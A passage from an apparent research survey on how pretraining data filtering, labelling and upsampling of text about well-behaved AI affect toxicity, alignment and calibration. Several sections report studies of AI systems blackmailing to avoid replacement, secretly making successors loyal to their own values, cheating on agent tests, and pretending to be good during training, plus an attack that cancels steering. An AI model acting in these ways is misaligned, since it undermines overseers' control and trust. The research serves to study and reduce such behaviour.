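One possible reason a quality filter makes a model more toxic is that the pages with high toxicity scores in these corpora also had higher quality scores than the rest. Books are the clearest case, since they are well edited but contain plenty of swearing and sex. A quality filter therefore gives toxic text too much weight. This can't fully explain the result, since deleting the *best* pages also raised toxic generation by about 10 percent. The measure is also noisy. The paper lists the model trained on all of C4 twice, and the two listings differ by about 4 percent on toxic generation.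 Unlike the effect of strict toxicity filters, the effect of the quality filters is not far larger than this difference.

Longpre and colleagues advise developers to prioritise toxicity recognition during pretraining, because later training can suppress toxic output. That advice assumes that suppression works at least as well on a model trained on a lot of abusive text as on one trained on less.

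### Keeping it and suppressing it later

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*. They trained one-billion-parameter models on C4 and added text from 4chan, an anonymous forum notorious for racist and obscene posts, in proportions from zero to 25 percent. They kept the amount of C4 fixed, so no effect could come from losing clean text.

They expected the extra text to help because of how networks store concepts. A network seems to represent many concepts as directions in the space of its internal activations, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must lie close together. Li, Chen and colleagues define the entanglement of concept i as

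E(i) = max |v(i) · v(j)| over all other concepts j,

where each v is a direction of length 1. Entanglement is 0 if the direction is perpendicular to all the others and 1 if it coincides with one of them. If toxicity is rare in training, its direction may nearly coincide with that of some commoner concept, and pushing the model away from toxicity would disturb that concept as well. In a toy network that had to fit 12 patterns into four dimensions, the entanglement of the rare patterns fell sharply as their share of the data grew.

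The evidence from the language models is less direct. The researchers trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations of each attention head, a small component of the network. Average accuracy was about 0.9 points higher in the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than in the clean one, and more heads yielded very accurate classifiers. This shows that toxicity had become easier to detect from the activations, but that isn't quite the same as being less entangled with other concepts.

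They then tried to detoxify the models in several ways. Steering shifts the activations of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction as the model generates text. Preference training teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. Toxicity scores run from 0 to 100 and are based on the models' responses to ToxiGen prompts. The loss is measured on ordinary web text.

| Later treatment | Toxicity, clean model | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, clean model | Loss, 10% 4chan |
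| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Fine-tuning on examples | 39.3 | 37.6 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| Preference training | 38.9 | 27.5 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

Without treatment, the model that had read 4chan was more toxic, as the frequencies in its training text would predict. After every treatment it was less toxic than the clean model. The most striking toxicity score, 2.6, is the least useful because it came with a loss of 3.23, which means that perplexity nearly doubled, from about 13 to 25. On a second set of prompts, the 4chan model's advantage under steering almost disappears when the losses are similar. Medium steering of the 4chan model gave a toxicity of 14.3 at a loss of 2.85, and strong steering of the clean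 model gave 13.3 at 2.88. Preference training provides better evidence for keeping the toxic text. On the same prompts, it left the clean model with a toxicity of 29.7 and the 4chan model with 13.0, at almost the same loss.

The experiment's largest run used only 26 billion tokens, less than 0.5% of the size of the Olmo 3 mix, and all the toxic text came from one forum. Steering worked best when toxic text made up about 10% of the training data, and larger shares made the steered models worse again. Li, Chen and colleagues say developers would have to find the right share for themselves. The benefit might shrink in a larger network if it arises because small networks have too few dimensions, but they did not test this.

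### Putting the filter's decision in the context

Labelling does not require such a balance between too much toxic text and too little. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, call their version conditional training. They split documents into sentences, scored each sentence with a toxicity classifier, and put a marker meaning "good" or "bad" in front of it. They then trained the model on all the text in the usual way. To generate text, they gave the model the "good" marker and let it continue.

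In a 124-million-parameter model trained on 3.3 billion tokens, labelling cut the average toxicity score of generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Korbak and colleagues ran similar experiments on personal information and badly formatted computer code. Filtering was the best or second-best method at reducing unwanted text in all three experiments, but for personal information and code it reduced general ability more than any other method. Multiplying each sentence's loss by a weight that rose with the sentence's score reduced unwanted text only slightly and still harmed general ability. In these experiments, labelling worked much better than graded weighting based on the same kind of score.

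Survey statisticians have had a related argument. *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling* (Gelman, 2007) opens by calling survey weighting "a mess", and Gelman later defends the article in *Rejoinder* (2007). Gelman's alternative is to adjust for known differences between sample and population inside a regression model, by including the variables used to construct the weights.

For the bus company, the variable is where people live. Instead of weighting its respondents, the company can estimate ridership for each group and combine the estimates using the groups' known shares of the parish. This gives 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 0 = 40 percent, the same answer as weighting. *Comment* (2007), a response to Gelman's article, makes the same point about a simple comparison of incomes, where weighting and modelling correct the bias equally well. The model is more useful when the question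 changes, because it also gives an answer for villagers alone, or for a parish where half the people live on farms.

A toxicity label does for a language model what the residence variable does for the company. Let g be the label. If a developer's weights depend only on g, documents with the same label all have the same weight. Selection is then no longer informative once the context includes g, and

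q(t | c, g) = p(t | c, g).

Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, give the formula for a model without a label, which has to guess it:

p(t | c) = Σ p(t | c, g) × p(g | c), summed over the labels.

Suppose 1,000 forum threads reach the same heated point and the next reply is an insult in 200 of them. A classifier labels 180 of those 200 threads toxic, along with 40 of the 800 harmless ones. The table gives the probability of an insult in each case.

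| What the developer does | With the "toxic" label | With the "clean" label | With no label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labels every thread | 81.8% | 2.6% | 20% |
| Labels every thread, then deletes 90% of the toxic ones at random | 81.8% | 2.6% | 4.7% |
| Deletes every thread labelled toxic | No data | 2.6% | 2.6% |

Given the "clean" label, the labelled model makes exactly the prediction that a model trained on the filtered text would have made. It has also learned the distribution of toxic text, so a moderator can use it to recognise insults and a social scientist to estimate how common they are. The last column requires a model trained to predict the labels as well as take them as input, as Korbak and colleagues' model was.

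### When the label is wrong

Inaccurate labels make the two distributions more alike. If the classifier catches only half of the insults and mislabels a fifth of the harmless threads, the probability of an insult is 13.5 percent with the "clean" label and 38.5 percent with the "toxic" one. If it labels at random, both are 20 percent, so the label is useless.

Labelling makes the same mistakes as filtering with the same classifier, but with different effects. If the classifier marks harmless text in a dialect as toxic as often as C4's word list deleted it, a model given the "clean" label will avoid the dialect just as a filtered model would. Because it was still trained on the dialect, it should interpret it better than the filtered model, but it may also learn to associate the dialect with abuse, which deletion would not teach it.

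Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) report an example of such a mistake in *Safety Pretraining*. One language model they considered for rating the safety of web pages from 0 (harmless) to 5 gave a 4 to an article about a student's robotic sunglasses, citing "self-harm and potential radiation exposure". They chose other scorers, but took the higher of two scores for each page because they would rather flag harmless pages than miss harmful ones. They did not test how the error rate affects the trained model.

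### Combining deletion, rewriting and labels

Maini and colleagues trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, adding one treatment at a time. They gave each model standard safety training and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics, which tends to erode safety training. The table shows how often the models then complied with harmful requests.

| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
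| --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 38.8% |
| Only pages with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, plus rewritten versions of pages scoring 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusals based on the worst pages | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons based on the worst pages | 20.0% |
| The same, plus markers in unsafe text | About 8% |

The markers work differently from Korbak and colleagues' labels. Maini and colleagues scattered a single warning marker at random through unsafe passages and never put it in safe ones. During generation, a program looks one step ahead, calculates how likely the marker is to follow each candidate continuation, and discards the half with the highest probabilities. By Bayes' rule,

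p(t | c, clean) = p(t | c) × p(clean | c, t) / p(clean | c),

so supplying a "clean" label and rejecting continuations that the model itself rates as unsafe are two routes to roughly the same distribution. The second depends on the model recognising unsafe text, which is the ability that Longpre and colleagues found toxicity filters to weaken.

Deletion alone made matters worse here but reduced toxic output in Longpre and colleagues' experiments. The two studies measured different things, and a model that writes few insults unprompted can still comply when someone asks for help with a crime. Maini and colleagues suggest that a model never trained on unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This explanation is plausible but rests on a five-point difference between two models.

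A follow-up by Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, gives partial support. They introduced the rewritten pages, refusals and markers at the start of training, after 20 or 60 percent of it, or never, and used only safe text before that point. Before any safety training, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. But the study compared it with models trained on treated text, not raw text, so the case that treated text beats deletion is stronger than the case that deletion is worse than doing nothing.

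These results also don't show that the benefit comes from keeping the information. More than half of the fall from 43.8 to 20.0 percent came after the researchers added refusals and moral lessons, which are new documents demonstrating the desired behaviour. Evidence on whether safe-only training loses knowledge is mixed. On a trivia test by Sam and colleagues, the model trained with treated text from the start scored 12.7 percent and the safe-only model scored 6.0 percent, but Maini and colleagues found almost no difference between unfiltered and safe-only training.

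Rewriting resembles imputation, in which statisticians replace a missing or unusable answer with a plausible one. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies the idea to 100,000 pairs of 4chan messages, to remove the abuse and keep any facts. Rewriting can still lose facts. Maini and colleagues' system turned a caption about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, into a conversation between a parent and a child. The part they show explains that lynching was wrong but leaves out the town and the year.

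### Later stages that ignore the labels

A label helps only if something uses it. Without one, a user who writes three abusive sentences makes the toxic distribution more likely.

Some developers train models to work without labels. *Beyond URLs* (2025) describes putting a page's web address before its text, which speeds up learning, and then ending with a "cool-down" phase on text without addresses, so that users needn't supply one. For toxic text, such a phase would risk undoing the benefit of labelling, because it would train the model to predict unlabelled text, insults included. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a large model whose training texts begin with their type, language, field and source. After about 3.8 trillion tokens, the developers kept these labels in the context but stopped training the model to predict them. That suits labels the user will supply, but it would suit Maini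 and colleagues' method poorly, because their method relies on the model predicting the marker.

The timing experiment shows that the best point to introduce treated text depends on how the model is used. When Sam and colleagues generated text by ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those trained on treated text only after the first 20 or 60 percent of training. When the program checked for the marker, introducing treated text from the beginning worked best. Starting later also reduced the total amount of treated text, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of timing from that of quantity.

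Labels seem to last better when the model learns them early. In Maini and colleagues' tests, harmful requests succeeded about 30 percent of the time if the marker first appeared in fine-tuning, compared with 8 percent if it was present from pretraining. The mathematics fine-tuning contained no markers, so the association learned in pretraining survived at least one stage without them. However, the safety training just before it included some marked examples, which may have helped preserve the association.

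Castillo and colleagues tried to stop the surrounding text from overriding the label. Their three-billion-parameter model receives labels through a separate part of the network, which the text cannot alter. They used 844 labels for features of the coming passage rather than one for toxicity, because adding a label later means training again from scratch. When an attacker added wording designed to cancel the steering, the model kept 92 percent of the effect. Two ordinary models steered by an instruction in the prompt kept 26 and 19 percent, and a third model, fine-tuned to follow a list of the same features, kept 73 percent. The tests covered steering towards a range of concepts and did not specifically measure steering away from toxicity.

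Such detailed labels take a lot of computing power to produce. Castillo and colleagues labelled 54 billion tokens and repeated them nearly ten times. They estimate that labelling fresh text for the whole run would have taken about half as much computing power as the training itself. A small classifier needs far less to produce a single toxicity score, and a developer who filters by classifier already has that score. Reflection AI nonetheless relied on filtering for Beam and left the rest to post-training, where it trained a separate safety model from the same pretrained network and then combined what that model had learned with the main model's abilities.

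## Upsampling text about well-behaved AI

Maini and colleagues got some of their best results by adding documents that showed the behaviour they wanted. Other researchers have tried the same with text about AI. Stories and essays about rebellious machines might teach a model to act like those machines when a prompt begins "You are an AI assistant". If so, a developer could improve the model's behaviour by making well-behaved AIs a larger share of the AIs in the corpus.

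### Four training mixes

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this with four models of 6.9 billion parameters. Each model trained on about 500 billion tokens of web text and 50 billion tokens of midtraining text. The mixes differed in what they contained about AI:

- The unfiltered mix had whatever the web text contained.
- The filtered mix left out documents that a blocklist flagged for discussing AI or for portraying intelligent non-humans, such as the computer HAL 9000, in a bad light. The list flagged 9.3 percent of the pretraining data, and the researchers filled the gap with repeats of other documents.
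- The positive mix was the unfiltered one plus synthetic documents, about 1 percent of the total, in which an AI faces a high-stakes choice and does what its developers would want.
- The negative mix had the same amount of synthetic text, but the AI makes the opposite choice.

The synthetic documents were written as news articles, research papers, lectures and stories. The researchers tested the models on 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model has to design its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' specification or, secretly, to the model's own values. The second answer is misaligned, meaning that it goes against what the developers intend.

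The synthetic documents covered the situations in 2,671 of the questions, which came from articles and podcasts about AI safety, but not those in the other 1,503, which came from a textbook. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned answer. The last two columns show the rates on the article questions after post-training, first without a system prompt and then with one that described the model as "helpful, honest, and harmless".

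| Mix | Article questions | Textbook questions | After post-training | After post-training, with prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Filtered | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Negative text added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Positive text added | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

Positive text had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to situations the documents did not cover. Post-training narrowed but did not close the gap between the positive and unfiltered models. It also moved the negative model ahead of the unfiltered one.

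Guessing would give 50 percent, so the unfiltered and negative models were both close to chance before post-training. The unfiltered model also had the strongest tendency to favour an answer because of its position, so its 45 percent may partly result from ignoring the question's content. Tice and colleagues had the resources for only one run per mix. Their positive documents also lowered average scores on seven tests of general ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

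In a further comparison, Tice and colleagues added stories with admirable AI characters, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion. These stories had much less effect than documents about high-stakes choices. The researchers suggest that this is because most of a story's text is plot and scenery, or because a small model cannot generalize from a kind companion in a novel to a decision about deceiving its developers.

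### Why a small addition can outweigh a large deletion

Adding the 5.5 billion tokens of the positive mix lowered misaligned choices on the article questions by 36 points, while filtering out about 50 billion tokens lowered them by 14. Simple arithmetic explains how the smaller change could have the larger effect.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 documents in which an AI could gain by misbehaving. The AI misbehaves in 900 of them and behaves well in the other 100. A developer can add good documents or delete bad ones, and the table shows the resulting share of good ones.

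| Documents added or deleted | After adding good ones | After deleting bad ones |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 18% | 11% |
| 400 | 36% | 17% |
| 800 | 50% | 50% |
| 900 | 53% | 100% |

If a corpus has 100 good documents and 900 bad ones, adding 100 good documents doubles the odds of good behaviour, from 100/900 to 200/900. Getting the same result by deletion requires finding and removing 450 bad documents. In general, adding k documents to the smaller group does more than deleting k from the larger one as long as k is less than the difference between the groups. The difference here is 800, so deletion does more only if the filter removes over 800 of the 900 bad documents.

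Tice and colleagues' filter removed most text about AI, whether the AI behaved well or badly, so it mainly caused coverage loss and left the model to extrapolate from text about people and other things. Adding positive documents directly changed the ratio of good to bad behaviour in text about AI.

The arithmetic also predicts that negative text would do little if it added to a group that was already large. This matches the direction of the results but not their size. On the article questions, positive text divided the odds of a misaligned choice by 8, while the same amount of negative text multiplied them by only 1.3. If the models simply copied frequencies, these effects would imply that the original corpus had about 25 documents with a misbehaving AI for each one with a well-behaved AI. The unfiltered model would then have made the misaligned choice 96 percent of the time, but it did so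 only 45 percent of the time.

### When the text arrives

In further runs, Tice and colleagues added the synthetic text only during midtraining, or only in an extra billion tokens of training at the very end, half of which were synthetic. The table shows how often the models made misaligned choices on the article questions after post-training, with no system prompt.

| When the text appeared | Synthetic tokens | Positive text | Positive, after post-training | Negative text | Negative, after post-training |
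| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 0 | 44.7% | 34.9% | 44.7% | 34.9% |
| Throughout | 5.5 billion | 9.2% | 13.2% | 50.8% | 26.9% |
| Midtraining only | 0.5 billion | 6.0% | 24.2% | 67.2% | 44.6% |
| At the very end | 0.5 billion | 0.9% | 15.2% | 73.5% | 45.7% |

Before post-training, adding positive text late in training had a larger effect than adding it throughout, even with a tenth as much text. A survey estimate doesn't depend on the order of the interviews, and the conditional formula has no term for order either. But training changes a network step by step, so the latest text can count for more than its share of the corpus. After post-training, the model trained on positive text throughout was slightly ahead of the one trained on it last. It is hard to tell from single runs whether the effect of early text lasts longer, especially as the midtraining version did worse than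 both.

Sam and colleagues studied timing more directly, though their text was about harmful requests in general, not AI. With ordinary sampling, introducing rewritten pages and refusals after 20 or 60 percent of training made base models safer than introducing them from the start, and this advantage remained after instruction tuning. After further fine-tuning on mathematics, starting at about 20 percent worked best. The model trained on this text from the start received the most of it but was not the safest, so safety did not simply increase with quantity.

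They suggest that a model needs a general grasp of language before safety text can teach it more than shallow rules, but they did not test this. However, starting early made harmful and harmless text easier to distinguish using the network's activations, and the models refused slightly fewer harmless requests under ordinary sampling.

### OpenAI's test

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes a March 2026 test that gave much weaker results. The company took a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of its reasoning models. It trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' positive documents (about 340 million tokens), another on 230,000 negative ones, and a third copy on neither. All three then received the same post-training in mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which might have hidden a difference.

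On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the positive model did best and the negative one worst, as expected. The differences were smaller than in the original study, and smaller still on the textbook questions. All three models chose the aligned answer much more often than the 6.9-billion-parameter models had.

The pattern did not hold outside those questions. OpenAI ran seven chat tests, including one for deception in conversations taken from real ChatGPT use. The positive and negative models scored about the same on five. Of the other two, the positive model did better in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and the negative model did better on a test of concern for human well-being. In agent tests, where a model carries out tasks such as programming problems that it can pass only by cheating, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

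Several differences between the studies could explain the gap.

| | Tice and colleagues | OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | 6.9 billion parameters | About the size of o4-mini |
| Stage | Throughout training, or late | Between pretraining and post-training |
| Synthetic text | 5.5 billion tokens, or 0.5 billion in late runs | 0.34 billion tokens |
| Other text alongside it | Yes | None |
| Post-training | Conversations and preference training, with some safety data | Examples and reinforcement learning, without safety data |
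| Tests | Two-answer questions | The same questions, plus chat and agent tests |

Training stage and amount of text look like the weakest explanations, since Tice and colleagues' late runs used only slightly more text and had large effects. Post-training and the choice of tests are better explanations. Tice and colleagues never gave their models chat or agent tests, because models that small can't do long tasks. The results therefore agree where they overlap, and OpenAI's result is a reason not to treat the 9 percent as a forecast of behaviour in general.

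Both of OpenAI's midtrained models also did at least as well as the untouched model on every chat test. OpenAI suggests that reading about misbehaviour of either kind makes it more salient, which might help the model learn good behaviour later. That would fit Tice and colleagues' study, where the negative model overtook the unfiltered one after post-training. The documents may also have taught the models to recognise a test, a possibility OpenAI did not rule out.

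Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic got better results from different documents. In *Teaching Claude Why*, they trained models on texts about the constitution, Anthropic's statement of how its model Claude should behave, and on stories about AIs that live up to it. The rate of blackmail in an agent test fell from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories were not about blackmail. They report that such improvements persisted through reinforcement learning. Fiction worked here, unlike in Tice and colleagues' runs. The documents described a whole character and its principles, which may carry over to new situations better than a large set of particular choices. But blackmail was also the test on which OpenAI's positive model did best, so the two companies' results are closer than they first appear.

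### Whether post-training overwhelms the prior

Some alignment researchers doubt that text about AI has much effect on a finished model. They accept that it shifts the prior, meaning how a model tends to behave before post-training, but perhaps only by a couple of bits, where each bit doubles the odds. Post-training applies orders of magnitude more pressure, and developers keep increasing it, so on this view post-training determines the model's final character.

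Suppose a model is equally likely to act as a good or a bad character. Bad text that shifts the odds two bits toward the bad character raises its chance to 80 percent. If post-training then shifts the odds ten bits the other way, the chance falls to 0.4 percent. It would have been 0.1 percent without the bad text, so the text made little difference.

Tice and colleagues' scores can be put in the same units. On the article questions, positive text shifted the odds by 3.0 bits before post-training, and 1.8 bits of that shift remained afterwards, so the sceptics' guess about size is roughly right. But post-training itself moved the unfiltered model by less than one bit, partly because its safety data covered toxicity and misuse, not deception or power-seeking. The sceptics have much stronger pressure in mind, so the prior's survival here is little evidence about the effect of heavier post-training.

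The opposing view is that early tendencies last. Tice and colleagues write that these tendencies "may be difficult to overwrite". They cite work by Ji and colleagues in which models drifted back towards what they had learned in pretraining. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites the same work as finding that behaviour learned in pretraining is far more robust than behaviour learned in fine-tuning, which further fine-tuning quickly erases.

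There is also an argument from what post-training can see. By Bayes' rule,

new odds = old odds × (probability of the training answers under the good character / their probability under the bad one).

A character that only pretends to be good gives the same answers in training as one that is good. The likelihood ratio between them is therefore 1 however many examples there are, and their relative probability stays where the prior put it. This is only a guide, because a network is not an ideal Bayesian reasoner. Kutasov and colleagues think something similar happened with Claude 4, whose safety training consisted almost entirely of chat. They think that when the model had to act as an agent, it fell back on what it had learned about AIs in pretraining. The model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude.

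Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed in *Model Spec Midtraining* that the prior can determine how a model generalises from the same data. They trained one model on documents that explained a taste for certain cheeses as a preference for affordable things, and another on documents that explained it as a preference for American things. Both models then learned from identical conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first model preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American positions on politics.

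In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) then checked how much contrary evidence such a prior can withstand. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. One set of documents described clerks who follow a charter of fairness rules, and another described clerks who maximise profit. They trained a model of about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of one set or the other, and then on 8,192 examples in which both motives lead to the same choice. On new cases where the motives conflict, the charter-trained model followed the charter 90 percent of the time, and the profit-trained model chose profit 92 percent of the time.

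The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2 percent, with cases where the clerk chooses profit over the charter. The charter model followed the charter only 13 percent of the time after this change, but in conversation it still recited and endorsed the rules about as often as before.

This result supports each side under different conditions. The prior determines whatever post-training leaves undetermined, but a few relevant examples can override it. The 164 examples were 2 percent of the fine-tuning data, but the two motives conflicted only in those examples, so in the conditional formula they make up 100 percent of the examples for that context.

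Real post-training is unlikely to stay neutral on every question that matters. When Baines and colleagues replaced the neutral examples with reinforcement learning on equally neutral tasks, and the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised charter-following by only 8 points over a control. This may partly explain why OpenAI found so little effect after a long course of reinforcement learning. Combining documents with well-chosen examples is more promising. In Li and colleagues' tests of harmful behaviour by agents, the combination reduced misbehaviour from 68 to 5 percent in one model and from 54 to 7 percent in another, and neither method alone achieved similar reductions. However, with enough examples that included written reasoning, fine-tuning alone matched the combination in one of the two models.

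### What a filtered model knows about AI

Filtering out text about AI could also make a model's beliefs about AI less accurate. A model that has read little about how AI systems fail would be a poor adviser to a government on AI risk and a poor assistant in research on preventing those failures. Tice and colleagues did not measure such beliefs, but their filtered model scored closer to random guessing on personality questions addressed to an AI. They attribute this to the model's poor understanding of how an AI system should behave.

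The benefit of filtering may not outweigh that drawback. Misaligned choices on the article questions fell to 4 percent when the researchers added positive text to a filtered corpus, compared with 9 percent when they added it to an unfiltered one. After post-training, the figures were 16 and 13 percent without a system prompt, so filtering no longer helped. A model may also discover ways to misbehave during reinforcement learning whatever it has read, and it might be safer if it had already read good arguments against them.

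Positive text about AI can also distort a model's beliefs. Tice and colleagues' documents include news articles and research papers about events that never happened, in which AIs nearly always do the right thing. A model that treats these documents as evidence would overestimate how reliable AIs are. Kutasov and colleagues made their stories clearly fictional, which should reduce this risk, much as labels do in conditional training.

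### Whether behaviour follows the weights

The effect of a kind of text can be far from proportional to its weight in the training mix, as experiments on factual knowledge show. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed invented biographies into web text. A model with 70 million parameters learned almost nothing from the biographies when they made up 25 percent of the mix or less, and began to improve steadily only above 30 percent. At 20 percent, training 16 times longer did not help, even though each biography then appeared about 3,000 times.

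Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity, much as Mohri and colleagues explained why small models fail to learn rare tasks. The model uses its capacity for common patterns in web text instead of the biographies until the biographies appear often enough, and this threshold is lower for larger models. One remedy is to delete some of the biographies at random and show the rest more often, keeping their total share of the data the same. The model then remembers more people in total.

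Each biography is a separate set of facts, but thousands of documents about well-behaved AIs repeat much the same pattern, which should take far less capacity to learn. If these documents had a threshold anywhere near 25 percent, Tice and colleagues' 1 percent would have been useless. The table uses Baines and colleagues' results as a rough check. It shows how often models followed the charter after neutral examples, compared with models whose midtraining text was unrelated to the charter.

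| Model size (parameters) | Midtraining tokens | Charter documents | Unrelated text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion | 50 million | 12% | 9% |
| 12 billion | 1 million | 18% | 21% |
| 12 billion | 5 million | 39% | 29% |
| 12 billion | 50 million | 65% | 22% |
| 27 billion | 50 million | 62% | 26% |
| 27 billion | 190 million | 75% | 43% |
| About 110 billion | 190 million | 90% | 37% |
| About 110 billion | 1 billion | 89% | Not tested |

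The 12-billion-parameter model's lead over the control grew gradually with the amount of text, from 10 points to 43 when there was ten times as much. In the largest model, the effect had already levelled off, so five times as much text added nothing. More text gave little protection against examples that favoured profit. Once these made up 2 percent of the examples, every model in the table followed the charter 17 percent of the time or less. Content also mattered, since replacing documents that worked through example decisions with the same amount of general description lowered the 12-billion-parameter model's result from 65 percent to 37.

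Behaviour therefore shifts in the direction of the reweighting, at least in situations close to those the added text covers, but the shift is not proportional to the weights. A document's share of the corpus is a poor guide to its effect, which depends more on how much other text bears on the same choice, what comes after it in training, and the size of the model. This makes small-scale trials risky. The 4-billion-parameter model showed no effect from the charter documents at any dose, so a developer who had tested them only on that model would have discarded them.

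## Whether filtered models give accurate probabilities

A developer who deletes reports of violence may get a better-behaved model that also underestimates how often violence happens. The conditional formula gives the size of this shift for a model that follows its training mix exactly. Researchers check the accuracy of a real model's probabilities by comparing them with how often the events occur.

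### Calibration and its measurement

A model is calibrated over a population if, among all the cases to which it gives a probability r, the event happens in a share r of them. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, write this as

P(Y = 1 | f(x) = r) = r,

where f(x) is the model's probability for case x, and Y is 1 if the event happens.

Suppose a model estimates the chance that investigators will uphold each of 1,000 complaints of police misconduct. A reliability table groups the complaints by the model's estimate.

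| Model's probability | Complaints | Upheld | Share upheld | Gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6% | 500 | 100 | 20% | 14 points |
| 20% | 320 | 160 | 50% | 30 points |
| 50% | 180 | 144 | 80% | 30 points |

The expected calibration error is the average gap, weighted by the number of cases in each group:

0.5 × 14 + 0.32 × 30 + 0.18 × 30 = 22 points, or 0.22.

Real models give many different probabilities, so researchers usually sort them into ten ranges of equal width and compare averages within each range.

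A model can have a low calibration error without being informative. Investigators upheld 404 of the 1,000 complaints, so a model that gave every complaint a probability of 40.4 percent would have no calibration error, but its probabilities would not distinguish strong complaints from weak ones. Nearly all the probabilities from the model in the table are far too low, but in a random pair of one upheld and one rejected complaint, the upheld one has the higher probability 75 percent of the time (counting ties as half).

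### Why log loss rewards calibration on the mix

If an event has probability p and a model gives it probability m, the model's average loss is

−p ln m − (1 − p) ln(1 − m),

which is lowest when m = p. For example, a model that gives 70 percent to events that happen 60 percent of the time has an average loss of 0.696, and changing its estimate to 60 percent lowers the loss to 0.673. Statisticians call a loss with this property strictly proper. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, notes that log loss is essentially the only strictly proper loss that depends solely on the probability of what actually happened, which is why a program can add it up token by token.

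A real network never reaches the lowest possible loss, so this argument alone doesn't show that it is calibrated. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) proves that a weaker condition is enough. A model is nearly calibrated if and only if no simple adjustment of its probabilities, such as turning every 70 percent into 60 percent, would lower its loss by much. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to whole answers from language models. It argues that pretraining is unlikely to leave such easy improvements available, but proves only parts of this argument.

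These results apply to the distribution on which the model has a low loss. Aboulalaâ shows that a model's avoidable loss is a sum over contexts, each weighted by its frequency in the corpus. Aboulalaâ does not discuss filters, but substituting the reweighted mix for the corpus gives

avoidable loss = Σ q(c) × D(q(· | c), model(· | c)),

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero only when the model's probabilities equal the mix's. The weights therefore determine which contexts matter most and also which probabilities count as correct.

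The model in the reliability table could already have the lowest possible loss on its training mix. Suppose the pool contained one report on each of the 1,000 complaints, and a filter deleted three quarters of the reports in which investigators upheld the complaint. The three groups would then have 25 upheld complaints out of 425, 40 out of 200 and 36 out of 72, or 6, 20 and 50 percent. The model's calibration error is zero on the filtered reports and 22 points on the actual complaints. More training on the same mix would not reduce the 22-point error.

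Cruz and colleagues point out that a model's probabilities generally cannot be calibrated to different populations at once, so they began each prompt by naming the population, US residents surveyed in 2018. This helps only if the model has learned how that population differs from others, and a filter can remove the text from which the model would have learned this.

### Tokens, answers and events

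A language model can be calibrated in at least three senses, each with a different standard of comparison.

| What the probability is about | What researchers compare it with |
| --- | --- |
| The next token | How often that token follows in similar text |
| The answer to a question | How often answers given with that confidence are right |
| An event in the world | How often the event happens in a specified population |

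A model can be calibrated for tokens without being calibrated for answers. If it repeats a misconception as often as web pages do, its token probabilities are calibrated, but it can be badly wrong about the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues would expect miscalibration on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, for this sort of reason.

*Identification and Honest Recovery from Semantic Observation Kernels* (2026) points out that when a model writes "70%" in a reply, that percentage is generated text and need not match the probabilities the model gives to phrases describing the event. A filter could shift a model's stories about police complaints without changing the percentage it writes when a user asks how often investigators uphold such complaints.

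### Calibration in base models

Base models, which have had no post-training, are well calibrated on many questions with a definite answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested models from four families, ranging from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on two sets of trivia questions and two of mathematics problems. They sampled 50 replies to each question and grouped replies with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They measured the model's confidence as the share of replies in the largest group. Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, and the smallest did about as well as the largest.

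The theory predicts that a model will be well calibrated if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. Step-by-step reasoning breaks that condition because the model can't predict where the reasoning will lead. Base models that reasoned before answering mathematics problems were indeed badly calibrated and underconfident. On easy problems, the most common answer was nearly always right, but well under 100 percent of replies gave it.

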